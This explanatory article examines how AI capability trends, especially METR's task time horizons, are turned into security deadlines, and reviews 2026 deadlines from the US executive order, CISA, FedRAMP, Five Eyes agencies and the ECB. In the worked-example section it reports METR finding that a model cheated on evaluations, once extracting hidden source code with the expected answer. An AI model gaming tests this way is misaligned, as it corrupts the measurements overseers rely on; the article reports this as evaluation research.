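# Setting Security Deadlines from AI Capability Forecasts: The Case For and Against

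## What is a trend-based security deadline?

In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for US civilian federal agencies, ordered those agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws within three days, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA (2026) said one reason for the order was AI, which "may further narrow" the time defenders have between the release of a fix and a possible attack.

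A trend-based security deadline is a date for completing a security measure, based on where AI capabilities are heading. An authority, company or industry group may use the trend to set the date or to defend it. AI systems are quickly getting better at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks, and the people responsible for banks, government networks and AI laboratories want their defences in place before the systems improve much further. The resulting deadlines range from days to years.

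### Flaws, fixes and model weights

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker could use, such as a web form that runs any command a visitor types into it. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps the attacker uses to take advantage of that weakness. A patch is the program maker's correction, and it protects only the machines on which somebody has installed it. It can also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch. Defenders therefore need to install each patch before attackers write an exploit for the flaw it fixes. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported that defenders may have only hours to do this, rather than the days or weeks the industry had counted on, and that Microsoft issued fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record. A rule about patching speed does not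 help against a zero-day vulnerability, which is a flaw that the program's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched.

AI models themselves also need protection. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model outside the developer's monitoring. RAND, a US research organisation, defined five levels of protection for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Theft is not a concern for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights.

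### A river and a wall

Suppose a town records its river's highest water level each spring, and for ten years the peak has risen by about ten centimetres a year. Those readings form a trend. A *capability trend* is a series of measurements showing how the abilities of AI models change over time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a trend with only two readings. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with less than ten minutes a year earlier. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The *doubling time* is how long such a measure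 takes to double.

Last spring the water stopped 60 centimetres below the top of the bank. If it keeps rising at the same pace, it will reach the top in six years. That statement is a *forecast*, and the assumption about the pace is part of it.

The town could build a wall, which would take four years from the council's vote to completion. Those four years are the *lead time*, the period between deciding on a measure and having it in place. The *deadline* for the wall is six years away, so the council has two years to vote. If the river were rising by 20 centimetres a year, it would reach the top in three years, and a vote today would be a year too late. Lead times in computer security also vary widely. A new data centre takes years to build. For flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers, the median time to a full fix was 43 days, according to figures from the telecoms company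 Verizon that CISA officials cited and CyberScoop reported.

A *trigger* is an observable event that starts an obligation, whenever that event happens. The town has painted a red line on a bridge pier, and when the water touches it, the police close the riverside road. This works because closing a road takes only an hour. For AI models, a *capability threshold* is a trigger set at a level of demonstrated ability, at which stronger safeguards become due. The council could also combine a trigger with a fixed date by resolving to start building the wall when the water touches the line or within two years, whichever comes first. The two-year limit is a *backstop date*.

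The example makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is. The town has ten years of gauge readings, and everyone can see where the bank ends. Measurements of AI models are recent, and nobody has established the level at which serious damage begins.

### Four kinds of deadline

People use the word "deadline" for four different things, and a forecast is of more use to some than to others.

The simplest kind of deadline is a date for finishing a security measure. FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its own use, set one within a week in response to CISA's order. It made its new rules on detecting, evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities mandatory by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). A forecast can help to decide when the measure has to be working. Comparing the forecast with the lead time also shows whether the date can be met.

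A deadline for submitting a plan requires much less. In July 2026 the chair of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board wrote to the heads of the large banks under its direct supervision. In her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she asked for an action plan by 31 October. A bank can meet that date without having changed anything on its network. The forecast matters more for the plan's contents than for the date, because the plan has to assume something about how fast attackers will move. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that planners use forecasts of human-level AI in roughly this way, as material for scenarios to prepare for, and not optimise around a single predicted year. New deadlines usually fall on people who already have other work, and Buch postponed the deadline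 for an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up staff.

CISA's three days are a remediation window, the number of days allowed for fixing a known flaw. A window has no fixed calendar date because the count restarts with each flaw. In the town, it would be a rule that the council clears any blocked drain within three days. How long a window can safely be depends partly on the interval between a flaw becoming public and attackers exploiting it, so that interval is the relevant trend to forecast. If Axios is right that the interval may now be only hours, three days is already too long for some flaws. If it keeps shrinking, the authority will have to shorten the window, perhaps more than once.

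The last kind is a target year for a long building programme. Plans for SL5 protection aim for 2028 or 2029 because they depend on buildings, specially procured hardware and organisations with the right skills, which a laboratory cannot add at short notice. Planners rely on forecasts most for this kind of deadline, since they have to choose a year long before they can see whether they needed the protection by then. These forecasts are also the least certain, because they look furthest ahead.

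One document can contain several deadlines, and a news report could accurately call any of them "the deadline". CISA's directive sets the three-day window, but it also gives agencies 60 days to update their processes and 180 days to begin meeting the new timelines, as CyberScoop reported.

### Calculated dates and justified dates

A trend can support a date in two ways. In the river example, the council extended a measured rate to the top of the bank to find the year. This is a *calculated* date, and anyone with the readings can repeat the calculation. Another council might look at the same readings, agree that the floods are getting worse, and decide to have a wall built by the end of the decade because its budget period closes then. This date is *justified* by the trend, which gave the council a reason to act but did not determine the year.

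A deadline is trend-based if changing the growth rate would require changing the date. Most of the official deadlines of 2026 do not appear to meet this test. CISA says in its notice that AI may narrow the time available to defenders, but gives no figure for how much or how soon. FedRAMP's deadline of 7 December is exactly 180 days after CISA issued its directive on 10 June, so the date follows from the day of issue and a round number of days. The three-day window partly reflects what agencies could manage, since a CISA official told reporters that CISA had discussed with some of them whether moving from weeks to days was doable. Buch describes the trend in words, as a shrinking gap between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and gives no reason for choosing 31 October over another day in the autumn.

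A trend-based deadline can be reasonable and still need to change when somebody revises the trend, which happens often and sometimes by a lot. Sarma and colleagues report that between two large surveys of AI researchers, taken a year apart, the median estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. A security programme whose completion date came from that median by a fixed formula would have had to finish thirteen years earlier too, while one based on the general view that such machines are likely this century would have kept its date.

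A calculated date can be checked and corrected, but builders cannot plan around a date that shifts with every new measurement. A justified date is fixed, which suits anyone who has to hire staff and sign contracts, but no new measurement can show it to be wrong by any particular amount. If progress turns out to be half as fast as the authority believed, the reason for the date becomes weaker, yet the date doesn't change until someone decides to reopen it. Critics can also mistake one kind of date for the other. Showing that a forecast was shaky undermines a calculated date, but it may do very little to weaken a justified one if the measure was overdue anyway.

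### The evidence dilemma

All of these choices are complicated by what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about the resulting risks accumulates slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may be relying on weak evidence and may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The dilemma is worse because major laws take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. Bengio and colleagues, whose mandate is to summarise the science, do not recommend how to resolve it.

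The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the same dilemma and added that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm in time. It also said that early-warning systems, some of which trigger specific measures when new evidence of risk appears, might ease the problem.

People disagree about which of the two errors is more likely. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They also argue that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation before, citing tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. The first remedy they propose is regulation that produces evidence. Sarma and colleagues present the case for early preparation, but also the opposite worry that premature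 rules can favour large firms that can afford to comply, and can discourage research whose loss can't be counted because it never took place.

How serious the dilemma is depends a good deal on lead time. The town loses almost nothing by waiting until the water touches the red line to close the road, but it can't wait that long to start on the wall, because that work takes longer. Buch makes a similar point about replacing today's encryption with methods that would withstand a future quantum computer. Practical quantum computing is still to come, but because the replacement may take longer than other security work, she tells the banks that it "must start now".

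Supporters of trend-based deadlines argue that some protections take so long to build that their deadlines must be set before the danger is clear, and that using even a rough capability trend to set the date is better than waiting. Opponents argue that such trends are too short and too easily revised to base a deadline on, and that obligations should begin when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability or when attacks occur.

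## How is a capability trend turned into a date?

The council in the river example found its date by division. Time horizons grow by doubling, so the calculation needs a logarithm, but the steps are otherwise the same. A planner picks something to measure, decides what level of it would be dangerous, fits a line to past measurements and extends the line until it reaches that level. The planner then subtracts the lead time to get the latest date to start work on the defences.

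### Measuring a time horizon

A percentage score on a fixed exam is hard to extrapolate because it cannot exceed 100%. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, proposed using task length instead in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR reasoned that AI agents struggle more to string many steps together than to perform any single step. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

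The method starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates. The contractors have no prior knowledge of the project behind each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

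AI agents then attempt the same tasks, of which there are more than a hundred. METR runs each agent six times on every task, roughly 1,000 runs in all, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Agents nearly always complete the short tasks and mostly fail the long ones, so a curve of success against task length slopes downwards. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of the task's length, which means that going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten to twenty. One way to write it is:

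*p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For a chance of 80%, *t* has to be *h* divided by 4^(1/k), so if *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. As long as *k* stays about the same from one model to the next, both horizons double at the same pace. METR finds that the two trends are very similar.

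A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, although people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. In an example from METR, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for security because an attacker can usually try again, but retrying doesn't help on a task the agent fails every time.

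### Fitting and extending the line

Each model is one point on a chart, with its release date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its horizon on the vertical axis. Growth with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time.

METR also tried fitting other curves to the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. These are sound reasons for not estimating a ceiling, but they don't show that growth has no ceiling.

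The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that growth may have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024, and forecasters still dispute which rate to use. Whatever the rate, the date follows from one formula:

*arrival date = today's date + doubling time × log2(target level ÷ present level)*

The log2 term counts doublings. A target eight times the present level is three doublings away, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. "Today" has to be the date when the present level was measured. If the measurement is from May but the count starts in December, the forecast date will be seven months too late.

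METR told the US government in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025) that AI systems had gone from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of over 30 minutes in five years, and that the trend implied month-long tasks within another five. The formula gives almost the same answer. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, which is 340 times half an hour, or 8.4 doublings. At seven months each, these take 59 months. METR used its forecast to argue for better security at AI developers, and for research funding so that new protections would be ready by the time they were needed, but it gave no completion date for that work.

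### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any official plan. Suppose a security team is worried about AI that can complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a skilled person a 40-hour working week. The example uses 3.1 hours as the present level, based on METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart on 8 May 2026. Forty hours is 12.9 times as long, or about 3.7 doublings.

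Counting from 8 May 2026, the 3.7 doublings take just under 26 months at METR's long-run figure of seven months per doubling, which gives an arrival date of early July 2028. At the faster rate of four months, they take just under 15 months, and the date is the end of July 2027. If the doubling time has fallen to three months, they take 11 months, and the date is April 2027. The last two columns of the table subtract a lead time from each date.

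| Doubling time | 40-hour level arrives | Latest start, 24-month lead time | Latest start, 6-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | April 2027 | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| 4 months | End of July 2027 | End of July 2025 | End of January 2027 |
| 7 months | Early July 2028 | Early July 2026 | Early January 2028 |

The example uses the 80% horizon because the 50% horizons of the best models had become too long for the test to measure reliably. On the day METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

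A later model would not have given a more reliable starting point. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and reported that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon would be higher if such runs counted as successes than if they counted as failures.

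Mistakes in the starting level can matter more than mistakes in the slope. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example at four months per doubling, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the arrival date by about six weeks. An error in the starting level by a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings and moves the date by nearly five months.

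The starting level also depends on whose tasks one uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on the company's internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The example assumes 80% success on tasks of roughly that length five months earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay that draws on data from OpenAI and Google, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research task an AI can handle, and that the gap is widening. If that is right, a planner who cares about messy real-world work should start from a lower level and perhaps use a longer doubling time. Halving the starting level delays the arrival date by one doubling time.

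The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which may not hold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, in its study of Anthropic in November 2026, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. A modest acceleration changes the example only a little. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 40-hour level arrives in early June 2027 instead of at the end of July. The effect grows with the number of doublings, so it matters more for distant targets.

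### Subtracting the lead time

The final step is a subtraction:

*latest start date = arrival date − lead time*

For a project with a lead time of 24 months, such as a specially built secure facility, all three start dates have passed by December 2026, the earliest by about 20 months and the latest by five. Because the lead time is so long, someone who expects three-month doublings and someone who expects seven-month doublings should both want work to begin at once.

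They would still disagree about what to do in the meantime. Work that begins in December 2026 ends in December 2028, 20 months after the ability arrives on the fast trend and five months after it arrives on the slow one. Someone who expects the longer gap has more reason to pay for temporary protection or faster construction.

With a lead time of six months, the two people reach opposite conclusions. On the fast trend, the team should have started in October 2026 and is already late. On the slow trend, it can wait until January 2028 and could spend 2027 collecting more measurements. Whether to start now therefore depends on which doubling time is right, so resolving that dispute is worth some effort.

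In December 2026 the earliest of the three arrival dates is about four months away and the latest about nineteen. Under all three forecasts, a measure that takes more than nineteen months should already be under way, and one that takes less than four can still wait. The choice of trend affects the decision only for lead times in between. A planner can therefore avoid much of the argument over trends by estimating the lead time first, though that estimate may also be wrong. Building projects overrun, and an extra year on a six-month project would bring its lead time to eighteen months, close to the nineteen-month boundary.

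The calculation estimates when a model will be able to do the task. Attackers may get that ability later, and a planner who expects them to can add the expected delay to the arrival date. The latest start date also includes no margin for error, and how much to allow depends on whether being late would be worse than being early.

### Where the 40 hours come from

The present level and the doubling times of four and seven months come from imperfect measurements, but the 40-hour threshold was not measured. It is a working week, which is a convenient round number. METR's scale describes how long tasks take people and does not identify a level at which attacks become intolerable. One expert might set the threshold lower, because a competent attacker can do real harm with a day's work, while another might set it higher, because a serious intrusion takes a team several months.

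Doubling or halving the target moves each arrival date by one doubling time. With four-month doublings, a target of 20 hours gives a date of the end of March 2027, and a target of 160 hours, about a working month, gives the end of March 2028. This one-year difference is slightly larger than the eleven months between the four-month and seven-month trends in the original example, and people who agree on all the data can still disagree about which target to use.

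The choice of target level can also undo the agreement that the long lead time produced. If the target is 80 hours and the doubling time is seven months, the ability arrives in early February 2029. A 24-month project then has to start by early February 2027, still two months away in December 2026. The long lead time therefore made the trend dispute irrelevant only for people who accepted 40 hours or less as the danger level. Anyone presenting a result like this should recalculate it for several target levels as well as several doubling times.

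Published proposals include some candidate levels, but these also rest on judgement. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect advanced AI to take a long time should revise their assumptions once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. Two working weeks are 80 hours, one doubling beyond the level in the example. They present this milestone as a sign that progress is running ahead of the slower forecasts, and do not claim that the danger starts with 80-hour tasks.

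A security team could choose a less arbitrary number of hours by timing experts on the steps of an actual attack. It would still need to decide which attack to use, how often the AI must succeed, and whether the AI is working alone or helping a skilled person.

A team setting a deadline this way would also need to check that its capability scale suits the threat. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its follow-up work in other fields found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons. A doubling time measured on software may therefore apply to other kinds of work more reliably than a horizon in hours. For example, a team worried about telephone fraud could not infer the horizon for fraud tasks from a 40-hour software horizon.

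### METR's longer tasks

The team in the example could have used METR's tasks to calculate when AI would reach the 40-hour target, but not to confirm that it had. In May 2026, METR considered those tasks reliable only up to 16 hours.

METR has since extended the scale. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who add in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

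A team that adopts the new tasks should use them to estimate both the current capability level and the trend, because horizons measured on different sets of tasks are not quite comparable. In its previous change, in January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The horizons changed somewhat, although most stayed within the earlier margins of error. A planner who combined an old starting level with the new trend would have seen the deadline move even though AI had not changed.

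The open-ended tasks raise a harder problem for the calculation. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long attack on a computer network probably requires both judgement and skill at tasks that software can check. Software can check at once whether an exploit works, and AI is improving quickly at work of that kind. Deciding which machine to attack next, or whether the defenders have noticed, depends more on judgement. A team that believes a lack of judgement holds attackers back would expect the threat later than the software trend implies, but could not use the formula to work out how much later.

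## Which security deadlines have authorities set in response to AI?

Between 2 June and 7 July 2026, President Donald Trump, CISA and the European Central Bank (ECB) each set deadlines for security work and cited AI progress as a reason. FedRAMP then moved one of its deadlines forward to match CISA's. The authorities described AI progress without giving a doubling time, a danger level or an arrival date, so nobody can recompute their deadlines from METR's measurements. The deadlines also differ greatly in how much work they require and in the consequences of missing them.

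### The executive order of 2 June

An executive order is the US president's instruction to government departments, so Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds officials, while participation is voluntary for AI companies. Trump states in the order that advanced AI makes the country stronger but introduces "new national security considerations". He cites no measurements of AI and names no model.

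Most of the tasks in the order have a limit of 30 days and others have 60, while the instruction that the Attorney General prioritise prosecutions of AI-assisted cybercrime has no due date. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) converts these limits into calendar dates, 2 July and 1 August. Four kinds of work fell due on the first date:

- The Committee on National Security Systems and the Secretary of War had to "prioritize" the defence of national security systems and military networks.
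- CISA had to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and expand programmes that offer AI-based defensive tools. It also had to make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks.
- The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.
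- The White House budget office had to find out whether existing grant programmes could pay for work on AI that detects vulnerabilities.

By 1 August, the government's personnel office had to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. Security agencies also had to set a classified threshold of cyber ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary scheme for examining such models before wider release.

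An outsider could have checked on 2 July whether the clearinghouse existed. It is much harder to tell whether the first task has been missed, because the order asks only for "appropriate and expeditious action", and a memo might qualify. These dates are for organising the work, and none is a deadline for a particular network to withstand a particular kind of attack.

The order sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and it makes the work subject to available funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. A department that misses its deadline because it has no staff for the work can therefore cite the order's funding condition as an excuse.

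### CISA's windows of 3, 14 and 60 days

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 eight days after Trump signed the order, and about three weeks before its own task under the order was due. According to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026), officials announced the directive as one of the first products of the order. CISA had already discussed the new time limits with a few agencies, so it had probably begun the work before Trump signed the order.

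Federal law obliges civilian agencies to follow such directives. The law exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. In CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), four questions decide how quickly an agency has to fix a flaw:

1. Is the affected machine publicly exposed?
2. Is the flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the list CISA started in 2021 of flaws that attackers are known to have used?
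3. Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
4. Does the exploit give the attacker total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every publicly catalogued flaw. An agency has to answer only the first itself, but it needs an accurate list of its machines to do so.

The answers put each flaw into one of four classes, to be fixed within 3, 14 or 60 days or at the machine's next upgrade. Press accounts differ on what puts a flaw in the three-day class. CyberScoop gives the example of a flaw that meets all four criteria, while Federal News Network reports that three are enough. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most specific description, going through the directive's table. On this account, the three-day limit applies when the machine is exposed, attackers already use the flaw,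 and they can either automate the exploit or gain total control. The three days include weekends.

An agency can sometimes change a flaw's class. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the deadlines depend on the circumstances, so taking a machine off the internet can give the agency more time to patch it. The slowest class lets an agency leave a flaw unpatched until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

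For flaws in the most urgent class, an agency must also carry out what CISA calls forensic triage, which means checking whether somebody broke in before it installed the patch. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026) notes that a patch generally does not remove an attacker who is already inside. CISA's accompanying guidance, as summarised by Inside Privacy, recommends that agencies determine within two hours whether the flaw calls for triage, secure the evidence and install critical patches within 24 hours, and finish a report within 72 hours, all counted from the moment CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. The binding deadline for installing the patch is three days.

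#### Why three days?

CISA chose a three-day patching deadline over a 24-hour one because three days "is both fast and the agencies will be able to meet it", senior CISA official Chris Butera told reporters, according to Federal News Network. Federal patching deadlines had averaged two to three weeks. CISA therefore based the new deadline on its judgement of what agencies can manage, not on a forecast of how quickly AI will let attackers write exploits.

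CISA gives AI as a reason for shortening the limits, but the statistics that Butera and a colleague cited when they introduced the directive are about defenders. CyberScoop reported Verizon figures showing that organisations had fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. These figures would be a good reason to set priorities even if AI stopped improving.

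CISA's shortest limit is three days instead of three weeks because of the AI trend. But the catalogue means that a flaw enters the three-day class only after attackers have used it somewhere, according to the Taiwanese account of the table. CISA also sets limits for individual emergencies. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported one such order, on flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear at the time.

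#### Can agencies meet the limit?

Agencies must start meeting the new limits by 7 December 2026. CISA hopes the rules will create no extra work overall, because agencies can postpone the less dangerous flaws. It tested the idea on the records of one large, unnamed agency. Only 1% of the flaws there fell into the three-day class, and the agency could have left about 60% until the next upgrade.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, welcomed the clearer rules but wrote that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up a three-day pace today. CyberScoop reports that he expects three-day deadlines to be frequent.

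His expectation is compatible with CISA's 1%. If an agency had 20,000 open flaws (an invented number), 1% would be 200 emergency jobs. The share is also a poor measure of how hard each job is. People often use publicly exposed machines all day, and somebody has to test the patch before installing it. One agency's records are not enough to show whether a smaller agency, with fewer staff and older machines, could do the same.

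Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) call the limits "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". They say CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that attackers exploit before the catalogue lists them, or flaws with no patch. Both gaps matter more if AI makes it easier to find zero-day vulnerabilities. The lawyers also worry that companies will mistake the federal limits for a schedule for every organisation. CISA urges other organisations to adopt similar practices.

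Reports will show which agencies fall behind. Agencies must automatically report their vulnerability status through a government dashboard, and CISA reports every year to the homeland security secretary, the White House budget director and the national cyber director.

CISA will also reassess the limits each fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov. This lets it regularly take new evidence about AI into account, but AI can advance a lot between reviews. Time horizons grow eightfold in a year if they double every four months, and a little more than threefold if they double every seven months. The safe patching time need not shrink by the same factor, because a model that can do longer tasks does not necessarily write an exploit sooner after a patch comes out.

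### FedRAMP's earlier date for cloud providers

CISA's directive does not directly apply to cloud companies, which hold much of agencies' data. FedRAMP closed part of this gap in a notice on 16 June, six days after the directive, by bringing forward the deadlines for the vulnerability rules it had introduced in August 2025. It moved the date the rules become mandatory from 1 June 2027 to 7 December 2026, and the end of the grace period from 1 January 2028 to 7 March 2027.

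During the shorter grace period, a provider that does not yet comply can keep its certification only under a corrective action plan, and all agencies receive notice of the plan. After 7 March, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any provider that still does not comply. Agencies rely on this certification when they buy cloud services, so revocation is the harshest consequence tied to any deadline in this group. FedRAMP's deadline also binds companies, while the executive order and CISA's directive bind only government bodies.

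FedRAMP's notice does not mention AI. The stated reason is that the directive made clear that CISA "will not accept slow incremental adoption" of better methods. AI therefore affected this deadline only indirectly, by giving CISA a reason to act. If AI progress turned out to be much slower than CISA feared, the downside for providers would be having to comply about six months earlier than planned, since they would have had to adopt the rules in 2027 anyway.

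One of the new rules also requires a provider to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they can't. This is stricter than CISA's own requirement, which is to evaluate whether they can. It also makes sense while AI is taking over steps that used to need a person, because a provider's assessment of what attackers can automate may quickly go out of date.

### "Not years, it is months"

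On 22 June the heads of six Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint appeal to business and government leaders. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agency heads predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's current expectations and transform both attack and defence, and they write that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

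This is a forecast with no compliance date. It is difficult to check because the agency heads do not specify which expectations they mean, how large a change would count as a transformation, or how many months they have in mind. A security team could not use the statement in the formula for a latest start date, because it gives neither a level nor a date.

The agency heads recommend five actions, which they acknowledge "are not new":

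- disconnect systems that do not need outside access;
- patch faster;
- deal with software that its maker no longer supports;
- tighten control over who can log in to critical systems;
- rehearse the response to a break-in.

These actions take very different amounts of time. A team may be able to disconnect a forgotten server in an afternoon, while replacing the old software that runs a bank's accounts or a power company's controls can take years. If the forecast of months is right, many organisations will not replace their oldest systems in time, so isolating those systems and preparing for a break-in become more urgent than replacing them.

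Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, signed this statement twelve days after his agency issued its three-day rule. He had the legal power to set deadlines for federal agencies but not for the companies the statement addressed, so the lack of a deadline is weak evidence about how urgent he thought the threat was.

### The ECB's request to the banks

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, about 110 of them according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026). In a letter of 7 July, Buch asked each one for an action plan by 31 October. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reports that the requirement covers the European units of the American banks JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

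Buch asked for concrete measures, with funding, named responsibilities and a timetable. In the short term, banks should protect the systems that outsiders can reach, patch faster and in larger volumes, improve their monitoring, and check that their technology suppliers can keep up. Longer-term work includes replacing outdated systems and rehearsing recovery from large attacks. Each bank chooses its own completion dates, so the single public date results in about 110 private timetables, which will determine when the protections are in place.

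If time horizons double every four months, they nearly doubled between Buch's letter and the day the plans were due. A bank that based its timetable on the AI models it knew in July, and assumed attackers' abilities would stay fixed, might have needed to revise its plan as soon as the supervisors received it. Buch's letter partly addresses this by providing for continuing discussions with each bank and monitoring of its progress.

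#### Did a particular model prompt the letter?

Buch calls the change "a long-term shift in the threat landscape" and denies that the risk is specific to any single tool, so on her account the trend justifies the request. The ECB (2026) had likewise written, in a letter to a member of the European Parliament on 25 June, that a new generation of models could make it faster and cheaper to find and exploit flaws.

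Other sources connected the letter with specific products. A law firm's briefing in Mondaq (2026) notes that the German supervisor, BaFin, had named Anthropic's Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Microsoft's MDASH as tools that can find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed. *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, presents the ECB's action as part of central banks' response to Mythos and other recent models. Euro-area banks did not have access to Mythos at the time, so they had to prepare for it without trying it on their own systems.

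Both accounts can be true. A long-term shift explains why a supervisor would want better defences, but it would have been just as good a reason a year earlier or later. The arrival of Mythos and similar models more likely explains why the ECB wrote in summer 2026.

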